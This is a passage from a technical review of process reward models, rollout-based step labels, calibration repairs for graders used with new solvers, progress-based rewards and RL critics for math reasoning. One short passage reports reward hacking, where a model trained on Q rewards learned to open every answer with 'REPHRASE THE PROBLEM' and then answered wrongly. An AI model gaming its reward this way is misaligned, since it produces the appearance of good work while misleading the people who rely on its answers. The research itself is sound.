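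This is the soft label from *Math-Shepherd* again, except that the completer is now the current version of the model being trained, and the number isn't used to judge whether a step is valid. It is a reasonable thing to reward if, as Setlur and colleagues argue, rewards should measure an actor's progress and not correctness. But the number still has to reflect the reasoning and not just the problem. When Qian and colleagues kept a quarter of the reasoning or less before resampling, training left the model worse than when it started. They explain that cutting the reasoning this early makes the estimate noisy, and that with no reasoning kept, it measures only how difficult the problem is.

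## A grader trained on a strong solver and used on a weak one

Rollout labels take a lot of computation, so developers have good reason to train a grader once and use it with many solvers. Those solvers are often weaker than the one that produced the labels, and the grader then overestimates their chances of success, as Qiao and colleagues observe.

### Two sources of error

Qiao and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. Let r(s) be the grader's score at position s, V^old(s) the success probability of the solver that produced the training labels, and V^new(s) the success probability of the solver now being scored. Then

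r(s) − V^new(s) = [r(s) − V^old(s)] + [V^old(s) − V^new(s)]

The equation holds because V^old cancels. The first bracket is the grader's error for the old solver, which comes from limited data and imperfect training. The second is the difference between the two solvers. It doesn't contain the grader's score, so more rollouts from the old solver cannot reduce it. With unlimited data and perfect training, the first bracket would be zero and the grader's error for the new solver would equal the second.

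In the running example, a grader that predicts the strong solver perfectly overestimates the weak one by 75 points at A (95% predicted against 20% actual), 85 at B (90% against 5%) and 32 at C (92% against 60%). Better training can increase the error. If an imperfect grader scores A at 80%, its error for the weak solver is −15 + 75 = 60 points, and perfect training would raise that to 75. When a grader is trained on the weak solver and used on the strong one, the second bracket is negative and the grader underestimates the strong solver.

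### A small solver as a test

Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error on problems that combine images and text. They trained a grader on an updated version of the dataset from *VisualPRM* (2025), in which each of about two million steps is labeled with the share of completions from that step that reach the right answer. The labels came from the InternVL2.5 series of open models.

They first compared the grader's scores with held-out labels from the same source, so that the solver stayed the same. On a familiar set of problems, the errors were centered on zero, with some spread. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems kept out of training, the errors were much larger.

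They then changed the solver to InternVL2.5-2B, a small model with two billion parameters. It completed each partial solution 16 times, and another language model checked the final answers. The grader now tended to overestimate the solver's success on UniGeo, a geometry set represented in the training data, and did so more strongly on MathVision, which was new to it.

UniGeo gives the clearer evidence for the second bracket. Its problems were familiar, so the first bracket should have averaged about zero, which makes the change of solver the likely cause of the bias. On MathVision, both the problems and the solver were new, so the larger bias could come from either bracket.

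### How far published graders overestimate

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how much existing graders overestimate a solver's chance of success. Each solver wrote eight solutions to every question, then eight continuations from each step of each solution. Park and colleagues compared the share of correct continuations with the grader's score.

They tested three graders: the 7-billion-parameter one that Zhang and colleagues released, the public *Math-Shepherd* grader, and ReasonEval-7B. The six solvers had one to eight billion parameters, and two of them, marked R1, were trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition.

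The table gives results for Zhang and colleagues' grader. The *calibration error* is the average gap, in percentage points, between the scores and the actual success rates within bands of similar scores. The "after" columns give the results after a repair described below.

| Solver | MATH500: right in one attempt | Error before | Error after | AIME: right in one attempt | Error before | Error after |
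|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 22.6% | 27.9 | 9.4 | 0.4% | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% | 23.7 | 15.2 | 2.7% | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 69.7% | 15.5 | 14.1 | 9.3% | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.9% | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.9% | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 13.1 | 9.1 | 7.8% | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 11.0 | 8.6 | 14.1% | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Before the repair, overestimates accounted for at least 70% of the squared error for every solver on MATH500, and at least 96% on AIME.

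Park and colleagues say that overestimation grows both for weaker solvers and for harder problems. On MATH500, the error rises from about 10 points for the best solver to 28 for the weakest. But on AIME the pattern nearly reverses, with the largest error for R1-Qwen, the most successful solver, and the smallest for Llama 1B. This may be because the grader sees only the written steps. A very weak solver makes mistakes that the grader can detect, so its low scores are accurate, while the R1 models may write plausible work that usually fails in the end.

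The error of 0.4 for Llama 1B after the repair is less impressive than it looks, because that solver almost never succeeds on AIME and a grader could get the same error by scoring everything near zero. Park and colleagues warn that this measure can reward a grader that returns the same average for every input.

The error before the repair comes from what the grader was trained to judge as well as from the change of solver. Zhang and colleagues trained their grader to judge whether steps are correct, so ideally it would score the correct step in A at 100%. The weak solver succeeds from there only 20% of the time, so Park and colleagues would count that score as an 80-point overestimate, although the grader is right about the step. They find the overestimates unsurprising because success depends on the solver, and the grader has no information about which solver will continue.

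Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats the solver's influence as noise, but Park and colleagues want to predict that solver's success, so for them the grader should learn that influence too.

### What an overestimate costs

Developers can use success probabilities to decide how many attempts to buy for each question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a developer who wants at least one correct answer with probability C needs

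N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up.

Suppose the target is 95% and the grader estimates p at 0.8. The formula gives 1.9, so the developer runs two attempts. If p is really 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so the developer needed nine. Two attempts include a correct answer only 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, and the developer still needs a reliable way to pick it out. The opposite mistake is less serious. If the grader estimates 0.3 and p is really 0.8, the developer runs seven unnecessary attempts but still meets the target.

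Park and colleagues tried this with a 99% target and at most 64 attempts per question. With the unrepaired grader from Zhang and colleagues, the formula gave an average of 1.04 attempts on MATH500 for each of the six solvers, because the grader scored each question before the solver had written anything. The formula gives a single attempt only when the score is at least 99%, so nearly every question must have scored that high. High scores make sense for a grader that looks for errors, since a blank page has none, but they don't measure the solver's chance of success.

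Llama 1B answered 22.8% of the questions correctly with this budget, about the same as with one attempt, and 47.6% when it always made 64 attempts. With the repaired grader, it averaged 41 attempts and answered 46.2% correctly. R1-Qwen averaged only 20 attempts and answered 85.7% correctly, compared with 86.4% for the full 64. On AIME, the repaired grader saved few attempts because it assigned every solver more than 90% of the maximum budget.

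### When the order of the scores changes

To choose the best of several candidates, a grader only needs to score them in the right order. Park and colleagues note that any increasing transformation of the success probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged. If the weak solver's chances were always half the strong solver's, a grader trained on the strong solver would give scores twice as high as they should be but still choose the best candidate.

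Finished solutions are also safe in principle, because their V depends only on whether the answer is right, which makes the second bracket zero. Results from *VRPRM* (2025) are consistent with this. It used one grader to pick the best of eight complete answers to visual reasoning problems from solvers with 8, 26 and 38 billion parameters. Average scores rose by similar amounts for all three: 21.8, 23.4 and 23.1 points.

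The order of unfinished solutions can change, because some steps are much harder for one solver than for the other. In the running example, a search that uses the strong solver's scores to guide the weak one would continue from A, where the weak solver succeeds 20% of the time, instead of from C, where it succeeds 60% of the time.

Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this. *Isotonic regression*, a standard method, fits new scores to the observed success rates without reversing the order of any two scores. For the weak solver, it would give B 5%. C should get 60% and A 20%, but A had the higher old score, so its new score can't be lower than C's. The closest fit gives both the average, 40%. The new scores are more accurate overall, but the search can no longer use them to choose between A and C.

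Park and colleagues tested isotonic regression and two other rescaling methods. These often helped with weak solvers such as Llama 1B, whose chances of success the grader overestimated fairly uniformly, but they typically worked badly on AIME.

### Refitting the grader to the new solver

Park and colleagues propose retraining the grader on the new solver's rollouts, so that it can use the content of each step as well as the old score. They collected rollouts on 500 training questions, with eight solutions per question and eight continuations from each step. If each solution has 20 steps, that comes to 640,000 continuations, and a developer has to repeat the work for every solver.

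They then replaced the grader's output layer and trained the new layer, along with a small number of added weights, by *quantile regression*. The grader predicts three values for each step, which the true success probability should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. For the 10% value, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which pushes the prediction down until the true probability is above it 90% of the time. They use this cautious value to set the number of attempts, because overestimates cause worse mistakes than underestimates.

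They also prove a guarantee for this procedure. With a 99% target and the 10% value, the guarantee is at best that the attempts contain a correct answer 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, of the time. The proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as those used for fitting and that the number of attempts is unlimited.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) replace quantile regression with *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another while moving its values as little as possible. They learn a map from the grader's scores to the new solver's success rates. The map also depends on the grader's internal representation of the step, so two steps with the same old score can get different new ones. The resulting model can estimate any quantile, and it never gives a higher quantile a smaller value than a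 lower one, as quantile regression sometimes does.

On AIME, optimal transport cut the calibration error by an average of 52%, compared with 25% for quantile regression. But Ma and colleagues used their own version of quantile regression, which trained only a new output layer. The original method also adjusted weights inside the grader, and it cut the error by an average of about 82%, based on the AIME figures in the table above. The two papers report different starting errors for the same grader and solvers, so their results are hard to compare, but the later comparison doesn't show that the original method is worse than optimal transport.

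Optimal transport can also make a grader's estimates worse. With the ReasonEval grader and the Qwen 7B solver on MATH500, it increased the average squared error from 0.143 to 0.216. Ma and colleagues say the result depends on how well the original grader ranks solutions, and that their method cannot recover useful estimates from an unreliable grader.

Both methods train the grader to predict a particular solver's success rather than judge whether the step is correct. A grader that originally detected errors therefore becomes a value model for the new solver. If it were refit perfectly to the weak solver, it would give the correct step in A a score of only 20%.

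When Park et al. and Ma et al. generated several complete answers to a question, they used the refitted scores only to decide how many to generate, and chose among them with the original scores. This is sensible because the solver's ability matters for how many answers to generate, but not for judging whether a finished answer is correct. It also takes little extra computation, because Park et al.'s method can produce both scores in a single pass.

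A refit also goes out of date if the solver keeps learning. *C-GRPO* (2026), a training method that derives thresholds from the current model's own answers, recalibrates them periodically because they shift as the model improves.

### Correcting scores without the new solver's rollouts

Some repairs don't require new rollouts. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses chance variation in the labels. If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, ordinary training treats 75% as the exact target, although another 16 might easily have produced 10 or 14 successes. The paper's grader, BetaPRM, predicts a success probability and how certain that prediction is, and training rewards it for assigning high probability to the observed count.

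This improved the choice among 16 answers by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model. The grader found human-labelled errors about as well as before. The method can reduce only the first bracket, because the certainty it learns is about the solver that produced the labels. When Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM with InternVL3-8B as the solver, its calibration error was 28.6 points, slightly worse than an ordinary grader's 25.7.

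Qiao and colleagues try to reduce both brackets with an ensemble of 20 small scoring units that share one language model. They first give more weight to units that predict held-out rollouts well, which addresses the first bracket. For the second, they multiply each unit's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the unit's score, so lower scores count more.

Suppose two units have equal weight and score a step at 90% and 80%. The adjustment gives the lower score about 7.4 times the weight of the higher one, so the combined score falls from 85% to 81%. If both units had scored the step at 90%, the combined score would have stayed at 90%. The size of the correction therefore depends on how far apart the units' scores are, and is the same whichever solver will continue. For the sign error in B, units trained on the strong solver might all give scores near 90%, and the adjustment would barely lower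 them towards the weak solver's 5%. The adjustment would also lower the scores for a solver stronger than the one used in training.

The ensemble still improved results for both solvers it was tested on. Calibration error fell from 25.7 to 18.6 points for InternVL3-8B and from 22.6 to 15.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and best-of-16 accuracy rose by 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. Both solvers are much larger than InternVL2.5-2B, the weak solver used to demonstrate the problem. The best strength for the adjustment varied between datasets, which suggests that the amount of overestimation does too.

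In a further experiment, they fitted the ensemble's weights to rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the actual solver. The calibration error fell again, to 12.6 points, but the accuracy of the chosen answers hardly changed, rising from 56.5% to 56.8%.

The best evidence that the ensemble also judges steps better comes from VisualProcessBench, a set of 26,950 human step labels. The ensemble scored 62.2, compared with 60.8 for BetaPRM and 59.8 for an ordinary grader. However, Qiao and colleagues used the same pass mark for every grader, counting a step as correct if its score was above 80%. Lowering the scores makes a grader reject more steps at a fixed pass mark, so some of the gain may come from a stricter standard. Choosing a separate pass mark for each grader would show how much of the gain remains.

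## Rewards that measure progress for a chosen solver

The repairs described so far either remove a score's dependence on the solver as noise or refit the score for each new solver. Setlur and colleagues instead let the developer choose a second solver, called the *prover*, and propose rewarding each step by its advantage, or progress, for that prover. They don't reward correctness because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution. A model trained to predict the prover's advantages is called a *process advantage verifier*.

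### Why progress and not success probability

Setlur and colleagues first argue against rewarding success probability itself, using an example from beam search. This method extends each partial solution it holds with several candidate steps, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the best, in this case two. The actor succeeds 60% of the time from position 1 and 30% from position 2. The table's last column adds half of each step's advantage to its Q.

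| Position | Next step | Q | Advantage | Q + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 1 | b | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | c | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 | d | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | e | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| 2 | f | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A search that ranks steps by Q keeps c and a. It drops d, even though d raises the chance of success by 0.20 and a lowers it by 0.05, because Q depends on both the quality of a step and the quality of the position before it. Adding the advantage to Q with any weight above 0.2 makes the search keep c and d.

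The actor is still more likely to succeed from a than from d, so a would be the right choice if the search had to finish from one of them. The reason to choose d is exploration, since a and c share the same opening lines and are likely to fail together, while d keeps a second approach available.

### The derivation

In training, Setlur and colleagues add the prover's advantages to the usual objective. The actor maximizes its chance of a correct final answer plus α times the prover's advantage, summed over the actor's steps. Policy-gradient training, the standard way to optimize such an objective, changes the probability of each step according to a weight. If only the outcome counts, the weight is Q^π(s, a), where π is the actor. With the extra term it becomes

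Q^π(s, a) + α · Adv^μ(s, a)

where μ is the prover. Setlur and colleagues call this the *effective reward*, and they use it for search as well as training.

The simplest choice of prover is the actor itself, but this has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The actor's advantage is Q^π minus V^π(s), and V^π(s) is the same for every step the actor could take at s. Subtracting the same number from every step's weight leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the steps' probabilities always sum to one. The advantage therefore contributes the same gradient as Q^π, and the total is 1 + α times the gradient from rewarding outcomes alone.

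A separate prover makes a difference only because the derivation holds fixed the positions the actor visits, so each step gets credit for its own progress and not for later progress. If later progress counted too, the prover would cancel out. In the running example, the weak solver's chance of success is 40% at the start, 20% after the correct step in A, and 100% once the solution is finished correctly. With the weak solver as prover, the advantages are therefore −20 and +80 points, which add up to 60. With the strong solver as prover, they are +4 and +5, which add up to 9. Each total is 100 minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so a given prover assigns the same total to every correct solution to the problem.

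*TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, relies on a 1999 theorem that adding rewards of this kind changes how quickly steps receive credit and which steps receive it, but not which policy is best. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that an actor that maximizes the total advantage of any policy also maximizes its own success, and that rewarding Q instead can produce a worse actor. In this ideal setting, the choice of prover cannot change which actor is best. The effective reward lacks that guarantee because it credits only immediate progress, and a badly chosen prover can make the actor worse.

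Rewarding Q failed in practice too. When Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its Q, the model learned to open every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover often succeeds after a restatement, so the restatement has a high Q, but its advantage is about zero because the prover was just as likely to succeed before it. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the model restated the question, wrote the correct formula and gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

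### Choosing a prover

A very strong prover recovers from almost any step and a very weak one fails after almost any step, so in both cases a step barely changes the chance of success. The advantages are then near zero, and training ends up rewarding outcomes alone. Setlur and colleagues call a prover *complementary* if its advantages differ clearly across the actor's steps and it does not rank those steps too differently from the actor.

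They suggest starting with a best-of-K version of the actor, which is the solver with repeated attempts described in the background. Its success probability is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table uses the weak solver as the actor and adds each prover's spread, which is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of its chances across A, B and C.

| Prover | A: correct but demanding | B: sign error | C: correct but plodding | Spread |
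|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver, one attempt | 20% | 5% | 60% | 23 |
| Weak solver, best of 4 | 59% | 19% | 97% | 32 |
| Weak solver, best of 8 | 83% | 34% | 99.9% | 28 |
| Weak solver, best of 32 | 99.9% | 81% | almost 100% | 9 |
| Strong solver, one attempt | 95% | 90% | 92% | 2 |

Four attempts separate the steps better than one, but 32 separate them much worse. When the actor's chance of success is small, K attempts multiply it by roughly K, so differences between steps that were hard to see become about K times larger. A best-of-K prover always ranks steps in the same order as the actor, so it cannot identify a promising step that the actor's own success rates would rank low.

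The table also shows how a weak prover can help a stronger actor. The strong solver's chances differ by only 5 points between A and B, while the weak solver's differ by 15. A prover is useful if its success varies with the actor's steps, even if it rarely succeeds. In imitation, by contrast, a weak teacher usually limits the student.

But the weak solver also prefers C to A, even though the strong solver does better from A. With the weak solver as prover, the effective reward is 0.95 − 0.20α for A and 0.92 + 0.20α for C, so any α above 0.075 favors C. The strong actor would learn to avoid sign errors, but also to add up products one by one. The second half of the definition of complementarity is meant to exclude provers that conflict with the actor too much.

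### What the theorem covers

Setlur and colleagues state a lower bound on how much the actor improves in one update. The bound is a positive constant times the learning rate times the sum of two terms: the variance of the prover's advantages across the actor's steps, and *alignment*, the average product of the prover's and the actor's advantages. Alignment is negative when the two advantages mostly disagree.

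The theorem assumes exact values of Q^π and Adv^μ for every step at every position, and an actor whose probabilities can be set separately at each position. It also assumes natural policy gradient updates with a small learning rate. In practice, a trained verifier supplies approximate values, and a language model uses the same weights at every position.

The variance term is also doubtful. A direct calculation of the update, to first order in the learning rate, gives the variance of the *actor's* advantages plus the alignment, without the prover's variance. Setlur and colleagues' proof in the 2024 version gets the prover's variance by reversing a sign. Suppose the actor succeeds 5% of the time after either of two opening steps, while the prover succeeds 80% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. The update moves the actor towards the first opening, but that alone leaves its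 success rate at 5%. A prover that separates steps well can still help over later updates, as the actor learns to finish from the better opening.

The paper's toy experiment is better evidence for this slower benefit. A small model had to write a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden run of five, and it got a reward only if the whole run appeared. With a prover of medium strength, it reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, while training on outcomes alone needed more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15, on a scale where the actor started at 5, made a difference. Outside that range, the advantages were close to zero at most positions. The experiment used nearly exact success probabilities instead of a trained verifier, so verifier errors did not affect the results.

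### Experiments on Gemma 2

For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned three of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the MATH competition problems. To train the verifiers, they labeled more than 300,000 partial solutions for each actor, using 20 rollouts per step, then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the labeled data. They calculated the success probabilities of best-of-K provers from the formula above, without further sampling.

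In the search experiments, the actor proposed three next steps from each partial solution, and the search kept those with the highest effective reward. An outcome reward model then chose among the finished solutions. The baseline sampled complete solutions independently and also used an outcome reward model to choose among them. Each actor's prover was the best-of-4 version of that actor. The compute figures compare the compute needed to reach the accuracy the baseline achieved with 128 solutions.

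| Actor | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10% | 5 times |
| Gemma 9B | 10% | 2 times |
| Gemma 27B | 8% | 1.5 times |

These figures come from the paper's plots and match the range in its abstract. The main text gives larger compute reductions, of 5 to 10 times.

Beam search also differs from the baseline by searching step by step, so some of the gain might come from that rather than from the scores. Two comparisons on the 9B model address this. Beam search with the effective reward was eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with Q alone. Using the verifier only to choose among complete solutions gave a gain of about 4% over the outcome model, less than half the gain from using it to guide the search.

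The choice of prover mattered roughly as predicted. For the 2B actor, best-of-4 beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam size. When Setlur and colleagues tried each model as a prover for the others, the 2B actor did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B actor did best with the 27B prover. The 27B actor did better with the 9B prover than with the 27B prover.

They then used the effective reward to train the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Both ended over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the baseline's accuracy in about a fifth to a sixth of the training iterations. The weakest prover, the original 2B model, worked best for both actors.

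Training with progress rewards also preserved more variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2B model trained on outcomes alone was less likely to find a correct answer than it was before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. The model trained with progress rewards did better than the outcome-trained one at every number of attempts up to 128. Outcome training penalizes every step of a failed solution equally, while the effective reward can still favor a step that made progress before the solution went wrong.

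The baselines were outcome models and estimates of success probability, so the experiments support rewarding progress over success probability. They don't compare progress with correctness, because no baseline was a grader trained on human step labels.

### When the actor improves

Complementarity depends on both the prover and the actor, and training changes the actor. A fixed prover's advantage for a given step stays the same, but the actor takes different steps as it learns. Once the actor stops making the mistakes that affected the prover's chance of success, its remaining choices may all have similar advantages under the prover.

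A best-of-K prover that is updated along with the actor has a different problem, because it can become worse than the actor at distinguishing steps as the actor improves. Suppose the actor's chances of success after each of two alternative steps are 20% and 5%. Best-of-4 widens the gap from 15 points to about 40. If training raises the actor's chances to 80% and 70%, best-of-4 gives 99.8% and 99.2%, a gap of less than one point, compared with ten for the actor alone.

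Setlur and colleagues tested part of this. In their reinforcement learning runs, both provers became weaker than the actor within a few updates, yet verifiers trained on those fixed provers continued to help. This is good evidence that a prover need not stay stronger than the actor, but weaker evidence that the provers continued to distinguish between the actor's steps, because the outcome reward also improved the actor and the accuracy curves combine the two effects.

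Setlur and colleagues expected a prover that is updated during training to work better, but they did not test one. They describe how to design good provers for a changing actor as largely an open question, and suggest training the two together as a two-player game. A developer could use their theorem to check a given prover against a given actor, but would have to repeat the check as the actor changes, and the problem with the variance term makes a high result less reassuring.

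### A better actor or a verdict on the reasoning

Xie and colleagues, whose repairs to rollout labels appear above, want a step's score to be independent of the solver, while Setlur and colleagues want it to depend on the solver. They disagree mostly about what the score is for. Labels that mark A and C as equally correct don't help much in training the weak solver, which succeeds three times as often from C. Someone checking a finished proof, however, has little use for a score that penalizes A by 20 points because a different solver would have struggled to continue.

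The case for rewarding progress in training is strong as long as a program can check the final answers, because the outcome reward then limits the harm from a step reward that favors odd steps. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy at locating errors only partly predicts its value in training, which also supports rewarding progress. The case is much weaker when people rely on the reasoning itself. An incorrect step that helps the prover reach the answer earns a positive reward. Setlur and colleagues accept this as part of exploration, but the step would mislead a reader who trusts the written argument.

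Progress labels can nevertheless be better than success probabilities at detecting errors. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared graders trained on the same 80,000 solutions with different labels. One set of labels used rollout success rates, and another used the effective reward, with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model as prover. The effective reward scored 49.6 on PRMBench, a test of step-level grading, compared with 38.8 for the success rates. It was also slightly better at selecting answers to MATH problems, at 47.2% against 45.4%. The two were about equal on AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes, at 0.757 and 0.759. The gain probably comes from subtracting the chance of success before a step, which removes the difficulty that was already there. That difficulty makes rollout-trained graders reject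 sound work on hard problems. The subtraction doesn't remove the difficulty of the step itself, so A would still get a low score from a weak prover.

The labels took 2.4 times as many generated tokens as ordinary rollouts. Lee and colleagues propose measuring progress by how much a step raises a model's probability of the correct answer compared with wrong ones. This needs no rollouts and used 2% of the tokens, and its grader scored 58.8 on PRMBench. The label still depends on a particular model's probabilities, but not on whether that model can finish the solution.

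### Later uses and the question of cost

Qu, Yang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to models that write long reasoning before answering. They divide the reasoning into blocks, each a separate attempt or change of approach. To score a block, they interrupt the model before and after it, make it answer immediately, and reward the change in how often the answer is right. The prover is the same network as the actor, but it has to answer without reasoning further. This makes it a different policy, so the argument against using the actor as its own prover doesn't apply. In the reinforcement learning version, the forced answers come from the current model, so the prover also changes as the actor learns.

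Progress rewards produced two to three times the gains of outcome rewards, though both gains were small. Averaged over five mathematics tests, one 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 54.5% to 55.9% with progress rewards and to 55.0% with outcome rewards alone. Another rose from 44.9% to 47.1% with progress rewards and to 46.0% with outcome rewards alone. Qu and colleagues note that both models had already been through extensive training of this kind or had learned from models that had, which left less to gain. The trained models also needed about a third fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy.

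In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards by cutting each solution at five points, running four continuations from each cut and crediting each segment with the change in the actor's own success rate. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this beat outcome-only training by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates while the dense-reward method made 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one continuation per cut reduced that 7.8-point gap to 2.2 points, and none of the four variants they tried beat outcome-only training when given the same amount of time.

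The actor was its own prover in these runs, and in that case the derivation predicts no gain except from less noisy estimates. The small lead per update fits that prediction. The results don't refute the claim that a separate, complementary prover helps, but they show that counting updates can hide a large amount of compute. Setlur and colleagues measure sample efficiency in training iterations, which leaves out the more than six million continuations their verifiers required beforehand for each actor. A trained verifier can be reused without repeating that work, while fresh rollouts keep up with the actor but must be generated at every update. A comparison at equal total compute, with a separate prover and the compute for its labels included, would test the central claim more directly.

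Progress can also be measured without any solver. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, scores how far the work has moved towards the task's goal and rewards changes in that score. The score reaches its maximum if and only if the final check passes, and any run that passes outscores any run that fails. Two agents that leave the work in the same state get the same score, even if one is more likely to finish. The developer doesn't have to choose a solver but does have to define partial progress for the task. This is easier for a software project with many separate requirements than for a proof whose key idea appears in a single line.

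## Value models that are told which actor they are scoring

Most of the evaluators described so far were meant to judge steps but ended up estimating a solver's success. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator called the *critic* is designed to predict how well the current actor will do.

### The critic and its baseline

Training should reinforce a success strongly if the actor nearly always fails at the problem, and only slightly if it nearly always succeeds. Training therefore subtracts a *baseline*, the actor's expected reward, from the reward it got. The difference determines how far to raise or lower the probability of what the actor did. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, gets the baseline from a critic, a model that is often as large as the actor.

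When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's target is V^π, the current actor's probability of answering correctly. If the critic instead scored the attempt itself, giving 1 to every correct attempt and 0 to every wrong one, the reward minus this baseline would always be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

A critic goes out of date as the actor improves. Suppose a critic learned its values when the actor was like the weak solver in the running example, and the actor is now as good as the strong one. When the actor writes the correct step in solution A, the old critic's value falls from 40% to 20%, while the actor's real chance of success rises from 91% to 95%. If training credits the step with the change in value, the step gets −0.20 instead of +0.04, so the update discourages a correct step that now helps the actor.

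PPO can also use the final reward minus the predicted value, and a stale critic then does less damage. At the start of the problem, the stale critic gives a correct solution 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 instead of +0.09, and a wrong one −0.40 instead of −0.91. The signs and the expected gradient are still right, because the same number is subtracted from every option's weight. But the updates are noisier, since the average squared difference is 0.34 instead of 0.08.

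Developers therefore retrain the critic alongside the actor, but it may still not keep up. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut responses at nine points and ran 128 continuations from each cut to measure the success rate. Between cuts, the critic's value moved in the same direction as the measured success rate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint, about the rate expected by chance, and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the actor wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution to an equation, and the success rate fell by 99 percentage points while the critic's value rose by 4.

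Wang and colleagues also derive what a change in value measures. For a fixed actor, the odds of success after a step a are

V(s′) / (1 − V(s′)) = V(s) / (1 − V(s)) × P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)

where s is the position before the step and s′ the position after it. The last fraction compares how often the actor takes the step in attempts that succeed and in attempts that fail. In the running example, the weak solver must take the step in A about 2.7 times as often in failed attempts, and the strong solver about 1.9 times as often in successful ones. A perfect critic would learn these ratios, which describe the actor's habits and say nothing directly about whether the step is valid.

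Their own critic adds up changes in log-odds instead of predicting each value separately. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 45.9% on mathematics, compared with 37.5% under ordinary PPO. But in a controlled comparison with a fixed actor, the critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time.

Other developers don't use a critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the actor attempts each problem several times, and the average reward is the baseline. This average always reflects the current actor, but it is noisy unless the actor makes many attempts. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the difference between each reward and the baseline is zero.

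### Knowing an answer and an answer being true

A baseline for a whole problem has to predict success before the actor has written anything. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) clearly distinguishes this from judging an answer. It calls the probability that a particular answer is correct P(True), and the probability that the model will answer a question correctly P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) is a claim about the model, whereas P(True) is a claim about the world, even if the model wrote the answer.

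The weak solver in the running example has a 40% chance of solving the sum, so its P(IK) should be 0.4. If it reaches the correct answer, 3,080, P(True) for that answer should be close to 1. A high P(IK) doesn't require knowledge. A model that picks at random would be right about three times in four when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) predictor by having models answer each trivia question 30 times and using the share of correct answers as the target. The predictor responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, a 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

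Such a predictor might learn only how hard questions are in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training data. They looked at questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

| Only model to answer correctly | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

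Each of the two models, A and B, gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about six points. Predictors trained to estimate A's success did equally well whether training started from A or from B. Predictors of B's success did somewhat better when training started from B. Much of what these predictors learned was probably how hard a question is for models in general.

Newer question-only predictors read the language model's internal states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fits a linear predictor to the activations at the last token of a programming task. It predicts whether the code the language model is about to write will pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. AUC is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5.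 No code exists when the prediction is made, so the prediction must be about the language model and the task rather than the code.

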